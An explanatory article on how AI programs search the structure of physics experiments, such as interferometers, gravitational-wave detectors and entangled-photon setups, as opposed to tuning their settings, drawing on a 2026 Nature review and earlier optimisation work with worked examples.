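# How AI searches for the structure of physics experiments instead of tuning their settings: the distinction in Nature's September 2026 review

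## The Nature review and the difference between structure and settings

Designing a physics experiment involves choosing components, such as lasers, mirrors and detectors, deciding how to connect them, and finding good settings for each one. Physicists have historically relied on experience and intuition to choose and connect the components, and they often use computers to find good settings. "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", a review published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, surveys programs that also choose and connect the components.

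The review's international group of authors includes Mario Krenn and Jonathan Klimesch of the University of Tübingen, Lukas Heinrich of the Technical University of Munich, and Philipp Haslinger, who works on quantum technologies and electron microscopy, according to the Polish news report *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?* (KopalniaWiedzy.pl). The claims attributed below to the review come from a University of Vienna press release and press accounts.

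*L'IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues* (Adrien, 2026), an article for the French site Techno-Science, reports the central finding that some AI tools now explore the form of an experiment itself, while other methods change only a few settings that people chose in advance. The more ambitious tools can choose which elements to use, how to link them and where to put them. Adrien lists four fields where researchers have already worked this way: quantum optics, particle detectors, antennas for neutrinos (particles that very rarely interact with matter) and gravitational-wave detectors.

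The reports differ slightly on whether AI designs outperform human ones or sometimes only match them. Adrien writes that in several of the studies, the machine-found configurations match or exceed what specialists designed. The University of Vienna's press release of 3 September, *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, makes the stronger claim that in various areas of physics, AI can propose experiments that give more precise results than human designs do.

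The idea is older than the review. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), a survey from the University of Vienna, covered computer-made designs in several branches of physics. It explained that quantum experiments are hard for people to design because quantum phenomena are unintuitive and the number of possible configurations grows very rapidly as parts are added.

### Interferometers, gravitational waves and entanglement

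Many of the examples in this field are interferometers. An interferometer splits a beam of light, sends the parts along different paths and recombines them. The combined light is bright when the crests of the two waves line up and dark when crests meet troughs, so changing the difference between the path lengths by a fraction of a wavelength changes the brightness. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, moving one mirror by a quarter of that distance lengthens the round trip by half a wavelength, which is enough to turn full brightness into darkness.

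A gravitational wave is a ripple in space and time, produced for example by two black holes spiralling into each other. As it passes, it stretches distances in one direction and shrinks them at right angles, then the reverse. An L-shaped interferometer suits this pattern because one arm lengthens while the other shortens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes the two such detectors of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. One is in Washington state and the other in Louisiana, and in each, laser beams bounce along arms four kilometres long. Even a strong wave changes an arm's length by only a few billionths of a billionth of a metre, several hundred times less than the width of a proton.

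Entangled photons, or particles of light, share a single quantum state. In an entangled pair, neither photon has a definite polarisation of its own, yet measurements on the two are more strongly correlated than separate, pre-existing properties would allow. Entangled states of many photons are difficult to make, and the state an optical setup produces depends on where the photons' paths meet. One of Krenn's early programs, MELVIN, combined the building blocks of standard quantum experiments to find setups for such states, according to Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived*.

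### The same components in different structures

Structure and settings are easiest to tell apart in a setup small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a laboratory's components are a laser, a light sensor, two mirrors and a beam splitter, which is a plate that reflects some of the light and lets the rest through. The beam splitter and the mirrors each have a reflectivity, the fraction of the incoming light power that they reflect. A reflectivity is a setting, an adjustable number that belongs to a component. Papers usually call settings parameters. The structure, which many papers call the topology, is the choice of components and how they are connected and arranged.

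The experimenters in this example want to detect tiny movements of one mirror. The objective of a search is a number that measures how well a setup does its job, usually with penalties for breaking physical limits. Here the objective is the steepest slope of the sensor signal, which is the largest change in the fraction of the laser's power reaching the sensor per unit change in the phase φ. Moving the mirror by a distance x changes φ by 4πx/λ, where λ is the wavelength. The only limit is that the laboratory has no mirrors with a reflectivity above 0.9.

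Start with a fixed structure, the Michelson interferometer, which is the L-shaped layout described above. The beam splitter divides the beam, each part travels to one mirror and back, and the two parts meet again at the beam splitter, which passes some of the light to the sensor. If the beam splitter has reflectivity R and the mirrors have reflectivities R₁ and R₂, the fraction of the power that arrives at the sensor is

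P = R(1 − R) [R₁ + R₂ + 2√(R₁R₂) cos φ]

and its steepest slope is 2R(1 − R)√(R₁R₂). Only the three reflectivities are free. The slope is largest when R is one half and both mirrors are at 0.9, and it then equals 0.45. No other choice of reflectivities within the limit gives more.

Now let the connections vary too. Place the two mirrors face to face, so that light enters through one of them, bounces back and forth many times, and leaks out through the other towards the sensor. Physicists call this a cavity. The beam splitter can stand in front of it with a reflectivity of zero, where it has no effect. If both mirrors have reflectivity ρ, and φ is now the phase that the light gains in one round trip between them, then

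P = 1 / (1 + F sin²(φ/2)), with F = 4ρ/(1 − ρ)²

At ρ = 0.9, F is 360 and the steepest slope is about 6.2, nearly fourteen times the best Michelson value. The gain comes from the arrangement rather than from better mirrors, because the light strikes the moving mirror many times instead of once.

The parts can also form a loop. The beam splitter sends light around it in both directions, and the two mirrors steer both beams back to the beam splitter. This layout, called a Sagnac interferometer, senses rotation well but is useless here. A steady displacement of a mirror changes both paths by the same amount, so the slope is zero whatever the reflectivities. LIGO's designers added mirrors to the Michelson layout to turn each arm into a cavity.

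In this example, two formulas are enough to predict how each setup performs. For larger setups, physicists need a simulator, a program that calculates a proposed setup's performance before anyone builds it. They also need a way to handle the number of possible structures. According to the University of Vienna release, physicists can combine the equipment of a typical laboratory in an almost incomprehensible number of ways. Five different components can be placed in a single row in 120 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million, without counting their settings.

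### Tuning and structure search as two minimisations

The distinction has a compact mathematical form. Write a design as a pair (s, θ), where s is the structure and θ is the list of settings. Let L(s, θ) be the objective, with its sign chosen so that lower is better. In the mirror example, L is minus the steepest slope. Tuning keeps a structure s₀ that people have chosen and looks for

min L(s₀, θ) over all allowed θ.

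Structure search looks for

min L(s, θ) over all allowed s and θ together.

A small change to a setting, such as raising a reflectivity from 0.50 to 0.51, usually has a small, smooth effect on L. Structure is different because there may be no intermediate design to try between a Michelson interferometer and a loop. Changing the structure can also change the length of the list θ, since each added mirror adds a reflectivity. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a review of AI in quantum research, describes a program called Klaus that reflects this distinction by combining a logic search over discrete choices with continuous optimisation.

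Adjusting more settings doesn't change which problem a program solves. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that physicists tune the components of an experimental workflow one after another, which leaves the whole far from optimal, and proposes optimising the workflow end to end. If the components and their connections stay the same, this is still tuning, because it varies all of θ at once but keeps s₀ fixed. Making the program faster or more sophisticated doesn't turn tuning into a search for structure either. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* discusses the *Nature* review alongside work at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, where AI manages an array of fine-tuning controls for Mu2e, an experiment that looks for muons turning into electrons. That AI works in real time on an apparatus that people have already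 designed. *When AI meets quantum information* also separates the two tasks in its outline of laboratory work, placing the design of the experiment at the start and the optimisation of control parameters after fabrication.

A structure search has one guaranteed advantage over tuning, at least on paper. Every design (s₀, θ) that tuning can reach is also in the larger set of designs (s, θ), because s₀ is one of the allowed structures. The lowest value in a set cannot be higher than the lowest value in a part of that set. So

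min L(s, θ) over s and θ ≤ min L(s₀, θ) over θ.

If s₀ is the Michelson interferometer and the alternatives are the cavity and the loop, the right-hand side is −0.45 and the left-hand side is about −6.2. If s₀ were the cavity, the two sides would be equal, and searching over structures would gain nothing. The inequality means only that searching over structures does no worse than tuning the settings of s₀. Whether it does better, and by how much, depends on the experiment, so the inequality is consistent with both the ties and the improvements that Adrien reports.

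The argument requires the human structure s₀ to be among the structures the program can reach. A program with no beam splitter in its list of parts could not produce a Michelson interferometer, so its best design might be worse than the tuned human one. The argument also requires both searches to use the same objective and the same limits on the settings. If the structure search could use mirrors of reflectivity 0.99 while the Michelson design had to stay at 0.9, the comparison would mix the effect of better mirrors with the effect of a better arrangement.

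More importantly, the inequality is about the true minimum, which a real search may not find. A structure's score means little until its settings have been tuned. If both mirrors in the cavity have a reflectivity of 0.2, for example, its steepest slope is only 0.32, below the 0.45 of the tuned Michelson interferometer. A program that tried the cavity only at those settings would rank it second and might discard the best structure available. This is a serious risk when time is short. With 100,000 possible structures and time for 100,000 simulations, a program could try each structure only once, yet tuning a single structure could take all 100,000. The loop's score, by contrast, is zero at every choice of reflectivities, so adjusting them doesn't show which direction improves the score, and only a change of structure can help.

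As a simple precaution, the researchers can tune s₀ first, add the result to the list of candidates, and keep whichever candidate scores best. The structure search then cannot return a design that scores worse than the tuned s₀, although this requires an extra tuning run. The guarantee applies only to the simulated score, so the chosen design may still perform worse than the tuned s₀ in the laboratory if the simulator leaves out something important.

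### What people decide

People must first specify the allowed structures, the allowed settings and L. According to Adrien, people still choose the scientific question, set the material limits and decide how to measure the quality of a solution. The program then explores configurations, generally in simulation. According to the Polish report, the algorithm receives a large database of possible experiments, a description of the laboratory's components and the scientists' goal. KopalniaWiedzy.pl also lists interpreting the results as a human task, and expects it to remain one even if Krenn's team achieves its ambition of building something like a universal physics simulator.

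The limits set on a search can decide its outcome. Without the cap of 0.9 on the mirrors' reflectivity, the cavity's slope would grow without bound as the reflectivity approached one, reaching about 65 at 0.99 and about 650 at 0.999. A program designed only to maximise the slope would select a perfect mirror. Adrien points out more generally that a configuration that is excellent on paper is of little interest if nobody can manufacture it or if real imperfections spoil it.

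The measure of success needs the same care. The cavity with mirrors at 0.9 passes more than half of the light over only about 3 per cent of each cycle of φ, so the distance between the mirrors must stay almost exactly right. The Michelson interferometer gives a usable signal over a much wider range. An experimenter whose mirrors drift would have to add a penalty for a narrow range to L, and with a heavy enough penalty the Michelson layout could come out ahead, even with the same program and the same list of components.

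This division of labour may be less tidy in practice. According to the subtitle of the July 2025 Quanta Magazine article, humans are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting", which suggests that they do more than write down a goal and wait. However, Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, argue for a research programme that would translate aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into objectives that a computer can calculate. If that worked, a program could take over some of the judgement about which experiments are worth looking for, which the reports on the *Nature* review still assign to people.

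## Tuning the settings of a fixed design

Conventional optimisation starts after people have chosen a structure. *Interferometer Techniques for Gravitational-Wave Detection* (Bond, Brown and colleagues, 2015) describes how physicists arrived at today's gravitational-wave detector layout one idea at a time. They began with the Michelson interferometer, then used folded paths or cavities to keep light in the arms for longer. They added a power-recycling mirror, which sends escaping laser light back into the instrument, and finally a signal-recycling mirror at the output, which can strengthen the signal at chosen frequencies. Optimisation then searches for good values for the settings of all these parts.

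### The tuning procedure

The experimenters first list the settings that may change, give each one a range, and leave the others fixed, often because changing them would be expensive or risky. Next they express the objective as a number to minimise. An optimiser, the program that does the searching, proposes a set of values. A simulator or the real instrument returns the number for those values, and the optimiser uses it to propose the next set. When the number stops falling, the experimenters check robustness by shifting the settings slightly and adding imperfections such as lost light, to find out how quickly the performance drops.

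Gradient-based optimisers use the slope of the cost. For a single setting θ with cost L, each step replaces θ by θ − η dL/dθ, where the user picks the step size η. In the Michelson example above, with both mirrors at 0.9, the cost is −1.8R(1 − R), where R is the reflectivity of the beam splitter. Starting from R = 0.2 with η = 0.25, the first step gives 0.47 and the second 0.497, close to the best value of 0.5. The slope of the sensor signal rises from 0.29 to 0.45, and further steps don't increase it.

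This works well when a simulator can calculate the slope. Otherwise the program has to estimate it by changing each setting slightly in turn. That takes at least one extra trial per setting, and measurement noise can hide the effect of a small change. The Nelder–Mead method, or simplex method, doesn't use slopes. With two settings, it keeps three trial points that form a triangle, and usually replaces the worst one with a new point across the line joining the other two.

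Bayesian optimisation suits equipment on which every trial is slow and noisy. Gu, Coe and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider Luminosity via s∗ Control*, describe the version they used at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The program fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to all the trials so far. For any untried settings the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and each setting has a length scale l that determines how quickly the similarity fades. In the simplest case there is one setting, one noise-free trial with result y, and a model that otherwise expects zero. The prediction at a distance d from the trial is then

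y exp(−d²/2l²)

At d = l the model predicts 61 per cent of y. At d = 3l it predicts about 1 per cent, and its uncertainty is close to the maximum because the trial gives almost no information about settings so far away. The program next tries the settings with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. Their predicted result may be good or very uncertain. The program then refits the model and repeats.

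### Tuning equipment while it runs

Gu and colleagues first tested the method in 2023 on an ion source that feeds Brookhaven's accelerators. The program adjusted the power supplies that steer and focus the beam, ten on the line leaving the source and nine on the line entering it. Each trial took about 46 seconds, because the supplies had to settle and the team averaged four measurements. Testing every combination of three values for each of the 19 settings would take about 1,700 years at that pace. The program used 70 trials on the outgoing line and 60 on the incoming line, and together the new settings raised the beam intensity by 68 to 71 per cent over the default. An experienced operator can reach a comparable intensity by hand in one to two weeks, whereas each stage of the automatic search took a few hours of beam time.

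The gain depends on how good the starting settings are. In 2025 the same team used the program on the collider itself to tune two settings that control where along its path one of the beams is narrowest. After the team deliberately spoiled these settings, the program found a good operating point again. But its two best trials raised the collision signal by only 0.036 and 0.021 kilohertz over the default settings, well within the noise of 0.078 kilohertz. The signal also barely responded to the two settings. The team used it as a substitute because the detector readings they wanted to improve arrived several minutes late.

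A running machine limits how far a search can move in one step. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning seven radio-frequency settings of a linear accelerator at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Large jumps could destabilise or damage the accelerator, so the tuning program could change a phase by at most 0.05 degrees and an amplitude by at most 0.02 per cent per step. It began with Bayesian optimisation, then switched to extremum seeking, which makes each setting oscillate at its own frequency and uses the response to move the settings gradually towards better values. Extremum seeking can follow the best settings as they drift with temperature and wear. Beam losses fell by about 25 per cent, but the team had time for only one run of each variant, so it could say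 little about which was best.

The simulations that Leon and colleagues ran beforehand show why a search needs a check at the end. With 2 per cent measurement noise, Nelder–Mead seemed to do best, but it had been optimising for the noise. When the team averaged each method's solutions and evaluated them again without noise, 82.05 per cent of the particles reached the end of the accelerator with the Nelder–Mead settings, compared with 82.96 per cent for a Bayesian search that favoured small steps.

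Knowledge of the physics can make the search smaller. At TRIUMF, Canada's particle accelerator centre, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues used a computer model to set the beam's focusing and Bayesian optimisation only for the steering (*Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, 2026). This took between a sixth and a quarter as many iterations as a Bayesian search over both.

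Tuning can also work without a simulator. *Bayesian Optimization for Ion Beam Centroid Correction* (2025), also from TRIUMF, describes a steering program that had no prior training and matched or beat expert operators on the live beam. An earlier neural controller trained in simulation did not transfer directly because the real beamline differed from the simulated one. An optimiser can learn from the hardware because changing a setting takes seconds, whereas testing structures this way would require experimenters to rebuild the apparatus for every trial.

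Cold-atom laboratories use the same methods. The 2025 review *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* describes how Vendeiro and colleagues tuned as many as 55 settings to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they share one quantum state. Their optimised sequence produced a rubidium condensate in 575 milliseconds, compared with 3 seconds for a manually tuned sequence.

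Tuned settings are fairly easy to interpret because each number belongs to a part whose function people already know. For example, *Optimizing loading of cold cesium atoms into a hollow-core fiber* (2025) reports that the optimiser and a manual scan of two settings found the same best point. The cold-atom review mentions a thulium experiment in which the optimisation revealed an unrecognised bottleneck, the loss of atoms through three-body collisions.

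More tuning eventually stops helping, as in the work on Mu2e at Fermilab, which HotHardware describes as real-time control. In *Fast Adaptive Neural Control of Resonant Extraction at Fermilab*, Whitbeck, Berlioz and colleagues (2025) used simulations to test controllers that adjust a magnet current so that protons leave a storage ring in a steady stream. They left deployment for later. The score is 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the flow relative to its average, so a perfectly steady stream gets the maximum score of 1.

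A standard controller with three adjustable numbers scored 0.68 whether the team tuned it on 10 simulated beam releases or 1,000, because its formula was too simple to benefit from more data. A neural network improved from 0.72 to 0.92 with the additional data. A score of 0.68 corresponds to fluctuations of roughly 68 per cent of the average flow, and 0.92 to roughly 30 per cent. Using the network changed the structure of the control program but not that of the experiment.

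### Eight interferometers with one cost function

Physicists can get past this kind of limit by tuning several structures and comparing the results. Miao, Yang and colleagues (2013) compared possible upgrades to Advanced LIGO this way, when that version of the detector was still under construction.

They were mainly concerned with quantum noise, which has two sources. Shot noise comes from fluctuations in the phase of the light and shrinks, relative to the signal, as the laser power rises. Radiation-pressure noise comes from fluctuations in the light's amplitude, which push the mirrors around, and it grows with the power. For the Advanced LIGO layout with a simple phase readout, the noise power at a given frequency is

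S = (K + 1/K) S₀/2

where K is proportional to the laser power and falls with frequency, and S₀ depends on the mass of the mirrors and the length of the arms. The sum K + 1/K is never less than 2, so no laser power can bring S below S₀. Physicists call this floor the standard quantum limit.

Squeezed light can lower the floor. It fluctuates less than normal in one property, such as phase, and more in another, such as amplitude. Radiation-pressure noise dominates at low frequencies and shot noise at high ones, so the ideal beam has reduced amplitude fluctuations at low frequencies and reduced phase fluctuations at high ones. A filter cavity, an extra pair of mirrors in the path of the squeezed light, can make the squeezing vary with frequency in this way. With 10 decibels of squeezing and no losses, S falls tenfold at every frequency. Tuning the original layout could not achieve this, because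 it had no squeezed-light source or filter cavity.

All the designs that Miao and colleagues compared used squeezed light. The filter cavity could stand at the input, where it acts on the squeezed light, or at the output, where it acts on the light travelling to the sensor. They combined each option with four interferometers:

- the signal-recycled layout of Advanced LIGO
- a similar layout with a signal-recycling cavity about a kilometre or more in length
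- a speed meter, in which an additional long cavity makes the output depend on the mirrors' speed
- a dual-carrier layout, in which a second laser beam provides a second measurement.

They tuned every combination with the same cost function,

C(x) = 1 / ∫ log₁₀[h_old(f) / h_new(f, x)] d(log₁₀ f), from f = 4 Hz to 4040 Hz

Here x is the list of settings, and h_old and h_new are the noise amplitudes of Advanced LIGO and the new design, including non-quantum noise such as the thermal vibration of the mirrors. The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times quieter the new design is at frequency f. A design that is twice as quiet at every frequency has a C of about 1.11, and one ten times as quiet has a C of 0.33. Because the integral runs over the logarithm of frequency, the range from 4 to 40 Hz counts as much as 400 to 4,000 Hz. Halving the noise in one of these ranges and doubling it in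 the other leaves C unchanged.

Miao and colleagues chose this function to reward improvement across the whole band, whereas earlier studies had optimised for particular astronomical sources. They warn that the outcome depends critically on this choice. The formula misranks designs that are noisier than Advanced LIGO on this average, because their C is negative and so lower than that of any good design. The search therefore has to be limited to designs that beat the baseline.

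Miao and colleagues used a simplex optimiser. For the signal-recycled layout with an input filter, it set the laser power to its limit of 125 watts, the transmission of the signal-recycling mirror to 12 per cent and that of the filter cavity's front mirror to about 249 parts per million. It also offset the filter cavity by 28.5 Hz from the laser frequency. Miao and colleagues repeated the comparison with more optimistic assumptions, including lower thermal noise, heavier mirrors and more laser power. The table ranks the four interferometers within each group, with 1 for the lowest cost-function value. The dual-carrier layout in the table is a version called local readout, in which the second beam barely enters the arms.

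| Interferometer | Input filter, moderate assumptions | Output filter, moderate assumptions | Input filter, optimistic assumptions | Output filter, optimistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local readout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed meter | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Signal-recycled | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Long signal-recycling cavity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Local readout ranked first every time, but Miao and colleagues recommended adding one input filter cavity to the existing signal-recycled layout. With a cavity on the scale of a hundred metres, this design gave good sensitivity across the band and tolerated optical losses well. Thermal noise hid most of the differences between the designs at low frequencies. Local readout also needed a second laser beam with its own filtering, and C contains no penalty for complexity, so people had to weigh that themselves.

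The input filter also did better in the robustness checks. If the filter cavity loses 20 per cent of the light, radiation-pressure noise with 10 decibels of squeezing rises from 10 to 28 per cent of its unsqueezed level, while shot noise hardly changes. A longer cavity loses less light because its front mirror can transmit more, so the light makes fewer round trips.

Output filtering has far lower noise in theory but is much more sensitive to errors. At a low frequency where K is 100, the formulas for a system without losses give a noise power of 0.0005 S₀ for output filtering and 5 S₀ for input filtering. An error of one part in 10,000 in both the filter's front-mirror transmission and its frequency offset raises the noise power to about 200 S₀ for output filtering and leaves it almost unchanged for input filtering.

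### From a short list to an open search

Tuning every structure on a short list, as Miao and colleagues did, takes more computing than tuning one design but needs no new method. The optimiser can still return only a structure that someone has already written down. The best tuned design on such a list is also a fair standard for judging a structure search. Researchers have used a tuned version of LIGO Voyager, a proposed later detector, in this way.

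One of their results comes close to an exception. When both beams of the dual-carrier layout resonated in the arms and their total power was fixed, the best power for one beam was zero, so the optimiser turned a two-beam design into a one-beam design by changing a setting. Tuning can switch off a part this way, but it cannot add one that people left out.

Miao and colleagues called extending their list "a rather daunting task" because there were so many possible combinations. They proposed treating everything between the mirrors and the sensor as a general filter. One approach was to optimise the filter's mathematical response directly, but the result would be difficult to translate into real optics. They preferred to place chains of cavities at the input, at the output and at two positions inside the signal-recycling cavity, and optimise the cavities' settings. The speed meter's extra cavity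 is a special case of this scheme.

A program that also decided how many cavities go in each position would be choosing the connections among given components. With up to three identical cavities in each of the four positions, there are 4⁴ = 256 structures. The next step is to expand the list of components. Miao and colleagues also considered cavities with a movable end mirror, which can change the amplitude of the light as well as its phase. If each cavity can be either kind, each position has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible chains, and the number of structures rises to 15⁴ = 50,625.

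If tuning one structure took an hour, the original eight would take a working day, the 256 would take eleven days, and the 50,625 would take nearly six years. Even the largest search would include only two kinds of cavity and four places to put them.

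## Describing setups so that a computer can change their structure

The filter-cavity example had only 50,625 structures because it allowed two kinds of cavity in four places. If mirrors and beam splitters can go anywhere, the number is much larger. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, estimate that one laser, two detectors and four optical elements, each a mirror or a beam splitter, give about 3,000 structures. Ten elements give more than 100 million. If every element has two settings, each of those structures has 20 settings to tune. At an hour per structure, tuning 100 million of them would take more than 11,000 years.

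Their appendix explains how to count the layouts. Suppose a layout has n beam splitters and m mirrors. Each beam splitter can face either of two ways, which gives a factor of 2ⁿ. The first has to stand in the laser beam, where it splits the path and leaves three places for the second, five for the third, and so on. The mirrors can then go on any of the 3n + 1 stretches of path. For given values of n and m, the number of layouts is

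2ⁿ × [1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1)] × C(3n + m, m)

where C(3n + m, m) is the number of ways to spread m identical mirrors over those stretches. With four elements, there are 1, 40, 336, 1,200 and 1,680 layouts containing zero, one, two, three and four beam splitters, or 3,257 in all.

That total excludes the choice of detector positions. If the two detectors can go at any two open ends of the light paths, the total rises to 89,160. With ten elements, the formula gives more than a trillion layouts even without counting detector positions, so the round figures are low. The formula also omits every layout in which light can travel in a loop, such as the Sagnac interferometer. But many of the layouts probably perform identically.

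There are too many possible layouts to draw by hand. To search them, a program needs an encoding, a way of writing down setups so that changing a symbol or number changes which parts are connected. The encoding determines which structures the program can reach and how it can change one into another.

### Lists of components

The most direct way to describe a setup is as a list of components, which a program can build one part at a time. MELVIN, the early program for quantum experiments described in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2016), works this way. Its toolbox contains beam splitters, mirrors, holograms and a few other parts, with a rule for how each changes a photon's state. MELVIN picks parts at random, places them in the available light paths, calculates the resulting state and checks whether it has the properties the user asked for.

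The rules work by substitution. A photon can carry a twist, which physicists call orbital angular momentum and count in whole numbers. Write a[3] for a photon in path a with a twist of 3. A beam splitter between paths a and b replaces a[ℓ] with

(b[ℓ] + i a[−ℓ]) / √2

so the photon is now in both paths at once, and reflection has reversed its twist in path a. Now add a hologram that raises the twist in path a by one. If the hologram comes before the beam splitter, a[3] becomes (b[4] + i a[−4])/√2. If it comes after, the result is (b[3] + i a[−2])/√2. The components and their settings are the same, but swapping two lines of the list has changed the structure and the quantum state.

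MELVIN's first task was to entangle three photons in new ways, using a fourth as a trigger. Parts could be placed in six paths, which gave about 10¹⁵ possible setups. A second task, which needed parts that move photons through a cycle of states, had about 10²² possible setups.

A list can describe any setup that can be built from the parts in the toolbox, and people can add new parts. MELVIN can also store a useful arrangement as a new part. But a program cannot half-swap two lines, so it has no gradient to follow toward a better list. The lists were also hard to understand. Scientists took weeks or even months to work out the principles behind some of MELVIN's setups, according to *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020).

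### Graphs of photon-pair sources

Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues replaced the list with a graph, a set of points joined by lines, in a program called Theseus. Each point, or vertex, represents a path leading to a detector. Each line, or edge, represents a source that occasionally emits a pair of photons, one into each of the two paths it joins. The edge's colour shows the photons' mode, such as horizontal polarisation (labelled 0) or vertical (labelled 1). The edge's weight is the amplitude for emitting a pair, a number whose squared size gives the probability of emission.

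A small graph has four paths, a, b, c and d, and four sources:

- source 1 joins a and b, in mode 0
- source 2 joins c and d, in mode 0
- source 3 joins a and c, in mode 1
- source 4 joins b and d, in mode 1.

The experimenters keep only the events in which every detector receives exactly one photon. Two sources then have to fire together, and their edges have to touch each vertex exactly once. Mathematicians call such a set of edges a perfect matching. Sources 1 and 2 form one and put all four photons in mode 0. Sources 3 and 4 form another and put them all in mode 1. Sources 1 and 3 don't, because they send two photons into a and none into d. Nothing in the experiment reveals which matching occurred, so the photons are in a superposition of both,

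w₁w₂ |0000⟩ + w₃w₄ |1111⟩

where w₁ to w₄ are the weights. If the weights are equal, this is a Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger state, or GHZ state, a well-known form of entanglement among several particles.

Deleting the edge between b and d means removing source 4 from the experiment. Source 3 then has no other source to pair with, so its photons never contribute to an event with one photon in each detector. The remaining state is |0000⟩, which is not entangled.

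Setting w₄ to zero has the same effect on the state as deleting the edge, which lets a program approach the deletion gradually. Suppose the other three weights are equal and w₄ is t times as large. The fidelity, which measures how closely the state matches the GHZ state, is

F = (1 + t)² / [2(1 + t²)]

F is 1 at t = 1, 0.9 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 0. A program can therefore follow the slope of F to move in small steps between a four-source and a three-source experiment.

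Theseus begins with every possible edge. For n paths and d modes there are d²n(n − 1)/2 of them, which makes 24 for four photons with two modes and 135 for six photons with three. Each subset of the 24 edges is a different graph, so 24 weights cover 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, graphs. The program minimises

L = (1 − F) + α Σ|w|

where α is a positive number below 1 and the second term pushes the weights towards zero. Once the fidelity passes 0.95 and the weights are small enough, Theseus deletes an edge, for example the one with the smallest weight, and optimises the rest again. If the smaller graph doesn't work, the program tries again from different starting weights, up to a fixed number of attempts. For the four-photon GHZ state, this process reduces the 24 edges to a ring of four, like the one in the example.

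The new encoding made the search much faster. On a benchmark of 81 kinds of three-photon entanglement, an earlier search over lists of components had found 51 in 150 hours of processor time. Theseus found 51 in less than 15 minutes and 76 within two hours. The two programs also use different search methods, but Theseus's method of following slopes depends on the new encoding.

Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus*, extended the method to single-photon sources, measurements, communication protocols and the logic gates of quantum computers. In PyTheus, users can express some physical requirements by removing edges from the graph before the search starts. For example, two photons that are to be entangled without ever meeting must come from different sources, so the user removes every edge between their paths. *Automated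 discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) applies PyTheus to larger versions of this task. The graph encoding is still in regular use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as one of the main tools for designing quantum experiments with AI, and *Polynomial neural surrogates for designing photonic quantum experiments* (2026) starts from the same 24-edge graph.

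A graph leaves out some of the hardware. *Virtual Reality for Understanding Artificial-Intelligence-driven Scientific Discovery* (2024) points out that one graph can represent several setups that give the same result. For example, experimenters could build the four-source graph from crystals with overlapping beams, on an optical chip, or with separate crystals and polarising beam splitters. The program therefore doesn't have to search through equivalent setups, but someone still has to choose one, and an expert may be able to simplify it further.

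### A template for gravitational-wave detectors

The photon-pair graph is unsuitable for gravitational-wave detectors, which depend on strong laser light, cavities and moving mirrors. For these detectors, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari invented the quasi-universal interferometer, an oversized template that turns into many different structures depending on which of its parts have no effect.

The template is a square grid of cells. In the middle of each cell is a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator, a device that sends light along different routes depending on the direction it comes from. Four mirrors enclose it, one on each side. Lasers or sources of squeezed light stand along the left, top and bottom of the grid, and a detector reads the signal on the right. The settings are:

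- the transmission, phase and mass of each mirror
- the transmission and phase of each beam splitter
- the power and phase of each laser
- the strength and angle of each source of squeezed light
- the lengths of the spaces between the parts.

A 3×3 grid has up to 187 settings, a 4×4 grid has 310 and a 5×5 grid has 463. Urania, the optimiser that Krenn, Drori and Adhikari wrote for the template, adjusts these settings.

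One cell can contain both the Michelson interferometer and the cavity from the mirror example. The cell has a laser at the top, another on the left and a sensor on the right, and its beam splitter is tilted so that it reflects light from the top towards the left. The table shows the reflectivities that produce each design.

| Part | Michelson interferometer | Cavity |
|---|---|---|
| Top laser | on | off |
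| Left laser | off | on |
| Beam splitter | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top mirror | 0 | any value |
| Left mirror | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bottom mirror | 0.9 | any value |
| Right mirror | 0 | 0.9 |

With the Michelson settings, the left and bottom mirrors are at the ends of the two arms. With the cavity settings, light from the left laser passes straight through the beam splitter and never reaches the top and bottom mirrors. Switching from the Michelson to the cavity settings raises the steepest slope of the sensor signal from 0.45 to about 6.2 without adding or moving any parts.

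A short formula shows how a mirror disappears. If the left and right mirrors have reflectivities R₁ and R₂, the ratio between the cavity's brightest and darkest output is

[(1 + √(R₁R₂)) / (1 − √(R₁R₂))]²

With both mirrors at 0.9, the ratio is 361. Lowering R₂ to 0.1 reduces it to about 3.4. At R₂ = 0 the ratio is 1, so the brightness no longer depends on the distance between the mirrors, as if the right-hand mirror were missing. A perfectly reflecting mirror closes a path and cuts off whatever lies behind it.

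LIGO Voyager, a proposed detector with the same basic layout as today's LIGO detectors, fits inside the grid in the same way. One of the grid's beam splitters divides the laser light between the arms. Pairs of mirrors kilometres apart form the arm cavities, others serve as recycling mirrors, and Faraday isolators route the squeezed light. The parts that Voyager doesn't need become transparent or stay dark. Since the grid contains Voyager, the inequality in the first section applies, and the best design in the grid should be at least as good as the best-tuned Voyager.

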